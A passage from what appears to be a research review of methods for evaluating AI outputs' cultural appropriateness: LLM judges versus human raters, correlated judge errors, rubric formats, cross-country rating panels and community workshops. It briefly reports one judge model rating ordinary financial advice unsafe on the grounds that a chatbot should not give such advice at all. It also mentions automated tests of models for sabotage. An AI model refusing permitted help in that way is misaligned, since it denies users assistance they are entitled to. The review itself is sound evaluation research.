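The gap between judge–judge and judge–person agreement also varied widely by language, from 0.23 in Bengali to almost zero in Telugu. The contrast between checkable and subjective criteria relies on only one checkable criterion. Hallucination fits poorly in the subjective group, since a rater with a reference book could often settle whether an answer invents a fact. The prompt limited the judges to general knowledge and ruled out browsing, so some of their errors on hallucination may reflect missing information more than different values.

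Many evaluations make language-model judges look better by comparing them with the average of several human raters. Averaging removes some of the noise from individual ratings, which makes the average easier to match. On task quality, the judges' correlation with the average of all three people was 0.52, higher than the 0.47 between two individuals, but this doesn't show that the judges outperformed people, because only the judges were compared with an average. The fair method is to hold out one person and compare both that person and the judge with the remaining raters.

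He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied this method to three published evaluations of judges in software engineering. The best judge from each study fell below the held-out person overall. GPT-4 models had seemed to beat human raters on items where people disagreed, but part of that advantage came from how the items were selected. If items are chosen because three raters disagree on them, agreement among those three is bound to be low, and any outside rater can seem better by comparison. A held-out human put in the judge's place on contested code summaries showed the same apparent advantage. Newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement, so the weaknesses in the Rwandan study may not be due only to the age of its models.

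The result also depends on who supplies the ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from both experts and crowdworkers. The judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so they were not answering at random, but the experts' ratings predicted those averages no better than the judge's scores did. A developer who reports that a judge "agrees with humans" should therefore describe the raters, including whether any were Tamil if the judge was evaluating wedding pictures.

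### Why averaging does not remove a shared error

If human raters cannot tell a Tamil groom's clothes from a Punjabi groom's, even a large panel of them gives a consistent but wrong score. A panel of LLM judges may do the same if sherwanis dominate the wedding pictures and descriptions in their training data.

How much a jury can help depends on how closely its members' errors are correlated. Let each judge's errors have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The error in the average of k judges then has variance

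σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The second term shrinks as the jury grows, but the first does not. If ρ is 0.4, five judges reduce the variance to 52% of a single judge's, a hundred reduce it to just under 41%, and no number can bring it below 40%. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of fully independent judges who would do equally well:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate among nine language-model judges from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same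 correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The jury reached 72.0%, and its best member alone 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Comparable estimates for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, though a standard based on a human majority favours humans.

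Other comparisons of juries found similar results. In 84 cases from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a different kind of automatic judge was confidently wrong, and the median verdict of three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 73 of them. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a single GPT-5 judge matched the average rating of the other participants better than 29 of 36 individuals did, and was equivalent to about two human raters. Adding people to a panel brought its rating much closer to the average, but adding more LLM judges helped only a little.

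For the Indian-language answers, Mukherjee and colleagues found that averaging judges' scores helped most on task quality, the checkable criterion, where two judges together matched the human reference better than a held-out person did. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation with the reference rose from about 0.25 for one judge to 0.38 for five. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of judges gives a ceiling of about 0.40, compared with 0.43 for the held-out person. On hallucinations, the ceiling was only about 0.01 below the person. These gaps are small, but they compare unlimited judges with a single person, and adding a second person would raise the human figure.

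A polished style is one possible source of shared error. Song and colleagues had Claude, GPT and Gemini score a model-written investment pitch for a company selling private tutoring to schoolchildren in China. All three scored it above 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident forecasts, but none mentioned that China had banned this kind of for-profit tutoring in 2021. When the researchers made each judge recall relevant knowledge before scoring, Claude's score fell from 9.3 to 6.5 and GPT's fell to 3.7, while Gemini's stayed at 9.9, so the judges agreed less than they had when none of them mentioned the ban.

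### Where judges match experts

Some LLM judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals to write 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with 19,356 criteria for marking the answers. For 101 of the tasks, two experts and three LLM judges independently marked whether each answer met each criterion. The average kappa between judge and expert was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.589 between the two experts. The comparison is fair because the researchers compared each judge with individual experts rather than with their consensus.

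*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports a similar result for OpenAI's medical benchmark. Physicians agreed with one another, and with the model that graded the answers, in 55% to 75% of cases.

The automated judge in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) agreed even more closely with physicians at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The study used 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgical patients and an AI assistant that answered questions about preparation and recovery. Two physicians classified each exchange, and a third could help settle disagreements. The judge followed the same decision tree as the physicians. It first determined whether the question was within the assistant's remit. If it was, the judge checked whether the answer was correct and safe; otherwise, it checked whether the assistant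 had properly declined or redirected the patient.

The judge and the physicians chose the same one of four categories in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. The researchers refined the judge's instructions on 132 invented questions and did not change those instructions for the real patients, so they did not tune the judge to the test data. The judge also received excerpts from approved medical guidance, which the judges in Rwanda did not have.

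The judge still passed 35 of the 357 assistant responses that the physicians considered incorrect, or about one in ten. It also rejected 50 that the physicians had accepted, half of them for being incomplete or not specific enough. The assistant and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a flaw in that model could lead the assistant to give a patient bad advice and the judge to approve it. Collaco and colleagues recommend using the judge to screen large numbers of exchanges and sending uncertain or risky ones to a physician.

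### Do yes-or-no criteria explain the difference?

Williams and colleagues suggest that rubric design may explain why their judges did so much worse than the one in HealthBench. Their judges scored every answer from 1 to 5 on the same eleven general criteria. The HealthBench criteria called for a yes or no on specific points, such as whether an answer gives the right dose. This explanation combines two differences between the rubrics, the scoring format and the content of the criteria.

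The evidence on rating format is mixed. A survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites work by Mallinar and colleagues in which splitting graded scales into yes-or-no checks significantly improved agreement between raters. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, nine experts and three LLM judges marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Agreement between the judges and the experts, measured by macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.53–0.57. It rose to 0.72–0.76 when the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

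Much of that gain may come from having fewer labels, since merging two labels removes every disagreement between them, and random guessing scores about 0.5 with two equally common labels but 0.33 with three. A proper test would have the raters mark the answers again with only two options. Li and colleagues collected separate ratings for each scale from 12 graduate students and six judges. Judges and students agreed best on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on one from 0 to 10, but the experiment did not include a yes-or-no scale.

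Two other results suggest that format alone is not enough. In the Indian-language study, the judges' ratings were much closer to people's on task quality, which had three levels, than on hallucination, which was a yes-or-no criterion. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), a Canadian–Singaporean study, used only yes-or-no questions. Six judges assessed a chatbot's responses to about 350 prompts, in English and in translation into five other languages. They answered six questions about each response, including whether the chatbot had refused, whether the response was safe and whether it took account of cultural cues in the prompt.

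On English prompts about violence and similar harms, Krippendorff's alpha between the judges was 0.90 for refusal but 0.03 for cultural sensitivity. On prompts seeking advice or decisions in areas such as finance, alpha for safety was −0.04, slightly below chance agreement, although the judges gave the same verdict 74% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice at all, while the other judges rated most of them safe.

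Vishnubhotla and colleagues also examined one judge's explanations in English and Hindi. The judge sometimes treated cultural sensitivity as the presence of cultural details and sometimes as the absence of stereotypes or discrimination. A yes-or-no answer does not show which meaning the evaluator intended. The study had no human ratings, so it measures the judges' consistency rather than their accuracy, although judges who give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question cannot all be right.

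The content of the criteria seems to matter more. The PRBench professionals had to write criteria that each covered a single point, contained all the information needed to mark it, and would lead most readers to the same verdict, which resolved much of the ambiguity before any judge saw an answer. The Mayo Clinic judge had detailed rules for borderline cases as well as the medical guidance. Longer criteria are not necessarily better, however. In *ResearchRubrics*, adding short examples to the experts' criteria raised yes-or-no agreement by one to three percentage points, whereas having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by about 20 points.

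These studies also differ in subject, judges and raters, so they cannot isolate the effect of specific criteria. Researchers could isolate it by having the same clinicians and judges rate the Rwandan answers under both general and specific criteria, using a five-point scale and a yes-or-no choice for each. If specific wording helps regardless of format, the judges should agree more closely with the clinicians under the specific criteria in both formats.

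Specific criteria also change what the evaluation can find. With a broad criterion such as "potential for demographic bias", the judge has to work out what bias might look like in a Rwandan clinic. A specific one such as "Does the answer assume that the patient can read?" is much easier to check, but someone who knows the patients has to think of it first.

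## Ratings by people from different cultures

People who know a culture can notice faults that no rubric covers. When many of them answer the same questions about the same outputs, an evaluator can also count how many object, compare models, and check whether automatic scores reflect the same faults.

### Stated and unstated expectations

For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) collected 10,911 ratings of 3,637 generated pictures from people in ten countries, including India, Japan, Iran, Brazil and Poland. They used GPT-4o to turn descriptions from the Cultural Atlas, an educational website that explains the customs of migrants' home countries to Australians, into short prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates. They kept a prompt only if at least two of three people from the country recognised the scene, which left 983 prompts. Four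 image models then each generated one picture per prompt, but safety filters blocked 295 pictures, mostly because the scene involved children.

Three people rated each picture, all natives of the country concerned who had spent most of their childhood there. They gave a picture a score of 1 if it matched the prompt, 0.5 if it partly matched and 0 if it did not. For any score below 1, they had to explain what was wrong and say whether the fault was explicit or implicit.

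Explicit expectations come from the words of the prompt, and implicit ones come from what a person who knows the culture would expect to see in the scene. If the prompt is "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding", the couple is explicit, while the sacred fire and the priest are implicit. The sherwani at the Tamil wedding breaks an implicit expectation, because the prompt didn't mention clothes.

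Raters gave the picture less than full marks in 44% of ratings. They attributed half of these lower ratings to explicit elements alone, 31% to implicit elements alone, and 18% to both, so they found an implicit fault in about 22% of all ratings. The 44% includes pictures that got half marks, so it is higher than the share of pictures that were useless. Average scores ranged from 0.63 for the open model Flux to 0.85 for OpenAI's GPT-Image.

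Many of the explicit faults were cultural too. For example, one prompt asked for families sharing dumplings at Chinese New Year, and Chinese raters complained that the food was baozi, a filled bun. A rater from another culture would probably have accepted the buns as dumplings.

About two-thirds of raters' complaints in Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned explicit elements, compared with about a third in Japan and Iran, where raters more often complained that a ritual, a garment or a local setting was missing. A metric that checks only the words of the prompt would therefore overlook a much larger share of the complaints from Japanese and Iranian raters.

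One picture per prompt is a small sample of a model's behaviour, so the researchers examined four pictures for each of 20 prompts that had produced cultural faults. For every prompt, the same fault appeared in at least three of the four pictures. For Pongal, the Tamil harvest festival, three pictures had flames on top of the rice. Stereotypes are harder to judge from so few pictures, since a picture of a poor village may be objectionable only when a model produces many like it. Raters flagged between 10% and 16% of pictures as stereotyped, depending on the model.

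People's overall scores can also hide such faults. The raters' overall scores correlated strongly with how well a picture matched its prompt (0.68) but only weakly with whether they had flagged a stereotype (−0.21). The second correlation is weak partly because few pictures were flagged, but an evaluator who collected only overall scores would still have learned little about stereotypes.

### How well automatic metrics match the raters

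Nayak and colleagues compared the ratings with seven automatic metrics. The table gives Spearman correlations for the two best metrics, the model one of them was built from, and a second person.

| Compared with a human rating | Match with prompt | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| VIEScore (GPT-4o with scoring instructions) | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| UnifiedReward (a model trained on human ratings) | 0.31 | 0.28 |
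| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (UnifiedReward before that training) | 0.17 | 0.14 |

CLIPScore, which compares the vectors of picture and prompt, did poorly on every criterion. TIFA did poorly on prompt match, perhaps because it turns the prompt into questions and therefore tests only explicit elements. VQAScore also relies on a model that reads pictures and text, and HPSv2 is a version of CLIP tuned on human preferences. Both did worse than the two leaders on prompt match. DeQA, a metric designed for image quality, had a correlation of about zero with people's ratings of quality.

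People agree only modestly with one another, which makes the best metrics look less bad. On prompt match, UnifiedReward's agreement with people was about four-fifths of the agreement between people. But a metric can give a score similar to a person's for the wrong reasons, and VIEScore's written explanations suggest that this happens. One prompt asked for a Japanese family with osechi-ryori, the traditional New Year dishes. Human raters objected that the food looked more like sushi and that the people held their chopsticks strangely, while VIEScore's explanation listed the prominent osechi as a strength. Four LLM judges gave such explanations an average of 2.19 out of 5 for how well they covered the raters' complaints.

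Giving GPT-4o the human raters' guidelines raised its correlation on prompt match only from 0.30 to 0.32. Training on human ratings helped much more, as the last two rows of the table show, even though UnifiedReward's training data did not target culture. The training probably improved the model's general ability to compare a picture with a prompt more than its knowledge of customs.

The researchers also had Gemini add cultural details to 200 prompts that had produced weak pictures. The average VIEScore rose from 7.3 to 8.4 out of 10. However, no people rated the new pictures, and VIEScore cannot confirm that they show the added details correctly, because it scores sushi as a match for osechi.

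### Why raters disagree

Krippendorff's alpha among the raters was low, at 0.32 for prompt match and 0.36 for the overall score, and their written reasons help explain why. Two Chinese raters both objected that a picture of a festival meal did not show Laba porridge, but they disagreed about how much this mattered, and one gave it 0 while the other gave it 0.5. In other cases, raters noticed different faults. One person said that the men at a Zulu ceremony should be wearing animal hide, while another objected to the scenery as well as the clothing.

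Age also seemed to affect ratings. Raters aged 45 and over gave an average score of 0.68 for prompt match, compared with 0.75 from those under 25. The gap was larger in Chile, at 0.45 compared with 0.77, but a few severe older raters could account for it because Chile had only 35 raters, with an average age of 31. The researchers compared these gaps with those from randomly dividing the ratings, which were about 0.01. Randomly dividing the raters instead would have been a better check, because each person's severity affects many ratings.

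Raters in Asian countries generally gave lower scores, but this doesn't prove the pictures were worse. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha et al., 2025) cites research in which Chinese and Japanese raters favoured the middle of a satisfaction scale while Americans readily gave high scores. Comparing models within a country avoids this problem, and GPT-Image consistently came first on prompt match. To compare countries, evaluators could have everyone rate the same few pictures, such as a plain photograph of a chair, and see whether some groups mark more harshly.

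### Judging a chatbot's behaviour in twelve countries

Cultural differences may also affect whether people think a chatbot has done anything wrong. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) recruited 60 lay raters, five in each of 12 countries, and gave each person 31 vignettes (short examples of a chatbot's behaviour). The vignettes covered eleven questions about what counts as a particular behaviour, such as whether a chatbot that presents both sides of an issue is always balanced, and whether helping with a practical task validates the belief behind it.

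Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the vignettes and adapted them to each country. One Philippine example is about usog, a folk belief that a stranger's greeting can make a child ill. The chatbot rejects usog as a medical explanation but helps record the stranger's visit alongside the child's symptoms. Raters judged whether this reinforced a delusion by choosing "yes", "partially" or "no", each shown with a reason Claude had already written.

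The researchers compared the most common answer in each country. Only one of the eleven questions had the same answer everywhere. By their count, four had opposite answers in different countries, but they also report that eight questions drew all three answers, which would make that number higher. Raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about scenes that invoked a stereotype, while raters in every country were lenient about practical help with a doubtful belief.

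These results are weaker evidence of cultural difference than they appear. Participants in each country read different vignettes, so Filipinos and Germans answered the same abstract question about different scenes. The prewritten reasons may have influenced their answers. The scenes also reflect what an American company's model associates with each country, and treating belief in usog as a possible delusion is itself a cultural judgement.

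Five raters per country are also very few. Suppose that people in every country split 60 to 40 between "yes" and "no" on some question, and that each country's answer is the majority view of five people. Each country would come out as "no" 32% of the time by chance, and all twelve would give the same answer only about 1% of the time, even though their populations were identical. In the study, agreement within countries was often low. The average weighted kappa was 0.28, ranging from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria, so we can be more confident in the Nigerian answers than in the French ones.

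The ratings were also used to choose an LLM judge. Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer as the human majority 68% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.63. That kappa is much higher than the 0.28 between individual raters, but the majority's answer is easier to match than one person's. The four candidate judges tended to give similar answers for every country, so they understated any differences between the human groups.

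### When adding a country changes a model's score

Ayad and colleagues next tested 13 models for six behaviours, including political bias and sabotage, in simulated conversations. They used a version of Bloom, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated testing. Some scenarios mentioned no culture and the rest were set in one of the 12 countries. Each combination of model, behaviour and setting had nine conversations. Gemini 3 Flash played the user and scored each conversation from 1 (the behaviour is absent) to 10 (strongly present).

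Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.78 for political bias when the scenario specified no culture. It averaged 2.72 across the 12 countries and 1.2 in Egypt. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the no-culture score and the 12-country mean is 5.3 to 6.8 points, so chance variation between conversations is unlikely to explain it, even though the no-culture score comes from only nine conversations.

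This was the largest gap in 78 comparisons, and most were much smaller. The confidence interval excludes zero in 14 of the 78, whereas chance alone would produce about four. The scores did not all move in the same direction. Kimi K2's score for sabotage rose from 4.67 to 8.31 when the scenarios had a national setting, while Claude Opus 4.5's score for political bias barely changed (2.56 and 2.45).

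The scenarios differed in topic as well as country, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be more even-handed in an Egyptian setting, or it may only be more even-handed on the topics those scenarios covered. Scenarios that specified no culture tended to reproduce the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while many of the others concerned religion or colonial history. The same model might take sides about gun control and stay neutral about a religious festival, wherever the user lives.

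Adding a country lowered the average political-bias score of 11 of the 13 models, which came from six developers. This also suggests that the drop came from the test, because a difference in the scenarios or the scoring is a simpler explanation than separate changes in 11 models. However, the models may also share a habit of taking sides in American disputes.

Another possible cause is the judge, Gemini, which may recognise partisan language about American politics but miss a sectarian hint in a conversation between Egyptian relatives. The human ratings can't be used to check this, because the raters saw the vignettes but not these conversations. Researchers could test it by asking Egyptians to score the same transcripts. They could also keep the dispute constant and change only the names and places, which would separate the effect of the country from that of the topic.

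Whatever the cause, 8.78 is a poor summary of the model's political bias around the world, because it covers only a handful of disputes, most of them probably American. The tests with a national setting are also limited because every conversation was in English. Many users in Egypt or France would write in Arabic or French, and the model might behave differently in those languages.

### Asking a model about its own values

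Survey organisations have already asked people in many countries about their values. Some evaluators give the same questions to a model and find the country whose answers are closest to the model's. This is much cheaper than recruiting raters, but the result can depend on how the evaluator presents the questions.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answers, so that "very important" came last instead of first, or asked the models to give the number of an answer instead of its wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. A model's answers could therefore seem closest to one country's when the options were in one order and to another country's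 when the order was reversed.

The experiment compared the shifts in models' answers after format changes with the differences between countries, and showed that a format change can outweigh the cultural differences an evaluator is looking for. People's answers also depend on how a survey is set out, and the experiment didn't measure how far they would shift under the same changes, so it doesn't show that models are less consistent than people.

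The answer options can even create a preference. Earlier research found that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality when it had to choose between saving people in two countries. Khan and colleagues reproduced a ranking of countries with a four-point scale that had no neutral option. When they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so all 11 countries came out equal. Neither result necessarily shows what the model would do in practice, because the four-point scale forces a preference and the neutral option may be the answer that training encourages for delicate questions.

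Models also give middling answers in other surveys. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), their value scores for all countries lay close together near the middle of nearly every scale, far from the human data. Such a model will appear to match countries whose people also give middling answers, even if it does not reflect their values in particular.

Instructing the model to answer as a person from a given country did not solve the problem. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. Prompts optimised on half of the questions reduced the ratio to 1.9, which means that people from another country would still, on average, have been a better guide to a country's opinions than the model. The researchers do not call such evaluations fundamentally invalid,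 but they recommend that evaluators register their methods in advance, so that nobody can try several formats and publish the most convenient one.

### Country as a stand-in for culture

How models rank can depend on who rates them. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 models and rated their answers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024). Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. These models are now old. Participants also chose their own topics, which may explain part of the difference, but they rated answers differently even when they had asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

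Even within one country, no model suited everyone. When Americans saw answers from four models, the most popular model was their first choice only 45% of the time. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 white Americans choose a model for everybody. The average American was slightly better off with this panel's choice than with that of a representative panel of 100, but non-white Americans were worse off. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, so differences between people who do not share a language may be larger.

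Such divisions are a reason to object to nearly all the studies above, which use country as a proxy for culture. Oh and colleagues give the example of gun control. A chatbot that frames the subject around individual liberty takes a recognisably American position, but many Americans put public safety first. Language is no better as a proxy, since a culture can share its language with many others or use several languages.

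The objection applies to the wedding picture. CulturalFrames recruited its 32 Indian raters by nationality. A rater from Punjab might accept the sherwani at a Tamil wedding, and two such raters would outvote the one Tamil on a panel of three. One Indian rater criticised a picture of a Sikh classroom, saying that Sikh girls do not wear turbans, although some do. The rater may have been describing the families they know.

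Nayak et al. and Ayad et al. both acknowledge the problem. Their defence is largely practical. Recruitment sites let researchers select people by country, reference works such as the Cultural Atlas describe customs by country, and people who grow up in the same country do share many customs. This defence is reasonable for pictures of a national holiday, but weak for pictures of weddings in a country as varied as India. An evaluator could recruit by region, language or religion instead, but a separate panel for every group would soon be expensive.

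Automatic cultural metrics can cover more groups. In *ExCAM*, Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) trained language models to find cultural errors in text. They took material from nine existing benchmarks, most of which people had checked, and treated it as correct. They created faulty versions by substituting wrong answers or having another model insert mistakes. The metric marks and explains each error, and deducts one point for a minor error or five for a major one. It can work with any group that a text identifies, for example by region, ethnicity or religion, and it needs no new panel for each test.

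On a test set with equal numbers of correct and faulty texts, the better version of ExCAM correctly judged whether a text contained an error about 80% of the time, more than ten percentage points better than GPT-5. The researchers also left each of the nine benchmarks out of training in turn and tested ExCAM on it. ExCAM did significantly better than the untrained model on six of them. On the irony benchmark, it did no better than guessing.

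Most errors in the test were artificial. Four annotators checked a sample of those that a model had inserted. For 94% of the 80 English examples, all three of an example's raters agreed that it contained at least a partly valid cultural error. This supports the labels, but chatbots' mistakes in ordinary use may be subtler. ExCAM also cannot correct for customs missing from both its training and the underlying model.

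The objection about country also applies to ExCAM. In its training data for survey questions, the most common answer in a country counts as correct. In one example, a chatbot playing a typical Malaysian answers "not well at all", and ExCAM reports an error because the most common Malaysian answer was "not too well". Leiter and colleagues warn that the metric may favour majority opinion in each country. The same bias could affect how it rates customs, so ExCAM might mark a Tamil Christian groom's suit as wrong, as a narrow answer key would.

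## Workshops and interviews with the communities concerned

A rating form records people's answers to questions the evaluator has already chosen. In a workshop or interview, participants can choose the prompts themselves, point out faults the form doesn't list, and argue about whether something is a fault at all. These sessions take hours and usually involve only a few dozen people.

### Thick and thin description

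In 1968 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a wink to distinguish thin description, which records that somebody closed one eye, from thick description, which records that the person was signalling to a friend. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz later made thick description central to the study of cultures. He pointed out that the same movement could be conspiratorial or flirtatious, a parody of somebody else's wink, or a rehearsal for one, though a film of the eyelid might look the same in every case.

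*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* applies the distinction between thin and thick evaluation to generated pictures. A thin evaluation might check whether a woman in a picture of India is wearing a sari. A thick evaluation also covers what the sari suggests to Indian viewers, one of whom associated it with very old-fashioned ideas about women. The paper recommends using both, because a thin evaluation is enough to find some faults.

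### What people object to when they choose the prompts

*AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, is based on focus groups with 15 people from Pakistan, 13 from India and eight from Bangladesh. Each person attended two 90-minute sessions with others from the same country. Between the sessions, participants suggested prompts, along with landmarks, artists, events and stories that would make good tests. The researchers turned these into 120 prompts for four image models. In the second session, each participant studied four pictures for each of four or five prompts and said what the models had got right and wrong.

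Some pictures missed the subject. *Heer Ranjha* is a love story set in rural Punjab, but the models left out Heer, the woman, and showed a man whom one participant compared to a North Indian monarch. In others, a dominant culture replaced the one in the prompt. Pictures for "Bangladeshi Language Day" contained Hindi text, although the day honours Bengali. Participants also objected to clichés. A prompt about people spending their day in Peshawar produced a dusty street with a few rickshaws, and a Pakistani participant said it lacked the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork.

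A Dalit participant, from the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, pointed out that a prompt for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali had produced an upper-caste celebration. A slightly different group might not have raised this objection, because the researchers did not recruit systematically by caste. All the participants spoke English and 17 of the 36 were academic researchers, so the group probably over-represented well-off city dwellers.

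The researchers also influenced what participants saw by rewording prompts, choosing which pictures to show and generating none during the sessions. They therefore call the study community-centred rather than participatory. The models are now old and the study was not meant to measure error rates, so its lasting contribution is the list of faults.

The 2025 study of thick evaluation, which Rida Qadri also led, gave participants more control. In a survey, 11 people from Sri Lanka, 11 from Pakistan and 15 from India wrote prompts that combined an identity with a local landmark or event, such as Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. Each person then commented alone on the pictures their prompts produced. The researchers deliberately did not define a "good representation". In workshops of about four hours, participants discussed these pictures, tried new prompts and debated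 what they wanted from the models. The researchers sorted the participants' judgements into five dimensions.

| Dimension | What participants considered | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Whether a real object has its real form | A wrongly shaped Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest building |
| Missingness | Whether expected things are absent | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, without beaches |
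| Specificity | Whether details belong to this culture or to another | Pakistani women in a style of dress more common in Arab countries |
| Coherence | Whether people, objects and actions fit together | People boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
| Connotation | What the picture suggests about the people shown | Pakistani men who all have beards |

An evaluator can check a generated image of the Lotus Tower against a photograph. Boating at a gurdwara is a harder error to catch, because many gurdwaras do have a pool and the evaluator has to know that nobody goes boating on it. Beards on Pakistani men are a fault only across a whole set of images, since many Pakistani men have one.

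Discussion also showed why people disagreed. In Pakistan, one participant asked whether AI should produce "very clean" cityscapes without electricity poles. Another said that ambassadors would want polished pictures, but that the group wanted the poles and the stray cats. When they discussed women's clothes, one person defended traditional dress as representative of the culture, and another replied that every picture showed it and that one in four could show a more modern woman. The participants largely agreed about how Pakistani women dress but disagreed about what the pictures were for. On a rating form, this would look like low agreement between raters.

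Participants also learned from one another. Some described how their regions celebrate the festival of Nauroz, with egg-breaking contests in one and music and sports in another, while one participant had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. Discussion can fill such gaps in knowledge, but it can also lead people to defer to a confident speaker. Having everyone comment alone first reduces that risk. Even after four hours of discussion, participants could not put all their reactions into words, and several could say only that a picture had the wrong "vibe".

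### Combining scores with discussion

*Back to the Communities* set out to build a benchmark. The researchers compiled a list of cultural elements from 27 studies and took it to three online workshops with 34 people. The participants added items such as gait and tribal marks, but those with expertise in cultural studies warned against any universal test of culture. The researchers gave up the benchmark and used the list to choose prompts instead.

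In one method, evaluators first write down who they are and what they expect to see. They then score at least three pictures per prompt and discuss the results with others from the same culture. The researchers who developed the method tried it on 312 pictures from Google's Gemini, covering eight countries. They and 16 people from outside the team judged pictures of their own cultures.

Evaluators found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning. The Swiss evaluators saw stereotypes everywhere but nothing demeaning, whereas the Ugandans called 60% of their pictures demeaning. The discussions explained this difference. The Swiss stereotypes matched the idealised image that Switzerland uses to attract tourists. The Ugandan pictures showed poor rural scenes, even when the prompt named the capital, Kampala, and one evaluator feared that they would put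 visitors off.

Scores alone would have been misleading in the Irish group, which gave pictures of families fairly positive emotional ratings. In the discussion, the evaluators laughed about how many of these families had alcoholic drinks, and one lamented that everybody must think the Irish do nothing but drink.

A majority vote would have hidden other faults. One picture of a "person in Switzerland" showed someone in Bavarian lederhosen. Two French-speaking Swiss evaluators rated it 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while the only Swiss German evaluator gave it a 1. The only woman in the Nigerian group, who was also the only one still living in Nigeria, found one picture demeaning, but neither of the two men objected to it. Agreement within groups was highest among the Pakistani and Irish evaluators, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 and 0.42 respectively. Both groups consisted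 of women of similar age, so the high agreement may be due as much to recruitment as to the pictures.

Each country had only three or four evaluators, so these percentages cannot show what Ugandans or Nigerians in general think. The researchers' views may also have influenced the results, since they designed the method, scored the pictures and led the discussions. They disclose that some of them believe the risks of image models outweigh the benefits, so readers can take this into account.

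### From interviews to a benchmark

Interviews can also determine what goes into a benchmark. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, began a health benchmark for India by interviewing five civil-society organisations, most of which already ran chatbots. The organisations described what people ask and what a good answer looks like. One said that health workers had not taken up its chatbot because they preferred to ask colleagues or search the web, a problem that scores for answer quality would not reveal.

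The researchers drew eight topics from the interviews, such as maternal health and elderly care, and added a catch-all category. Fifteen paid data workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then wrote 810 questions they might ask a doctor or pharmacist. Many of these questions involve family and custom as well as medicine. One person had heard from a friend that women who often wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Another asked whether to believe the older women at home or the hospital doctors about breastfeeding right after birth.

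A group of 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, compared answers from three models and rated them for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They recorded a spoken explanation for each choice. Overall they preferred Alibaba's Qwen3, while GPT-4o as a judge preferred Sarvam-M, an Indian model. Their scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with those of either LLM judge, compared with 0.40 between the two judges. Disagreement among the people may explain part of this gap. They agreed only moderately in the comparison of judges in Indian languages that reused this health data.

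The four criteria leave out some of what the organisations said. They wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for missing details, but the benchmark tests only single answers. They also wanted answers to take account of the user's family and social situation, which none of the criteria mentions. An evaluator could still count this under helpfulness, but the score would not show whether anyone had. The organisations did not always agree. One favoured reassuring, even slightly optimistic answers, while another wanted complete facts with references.

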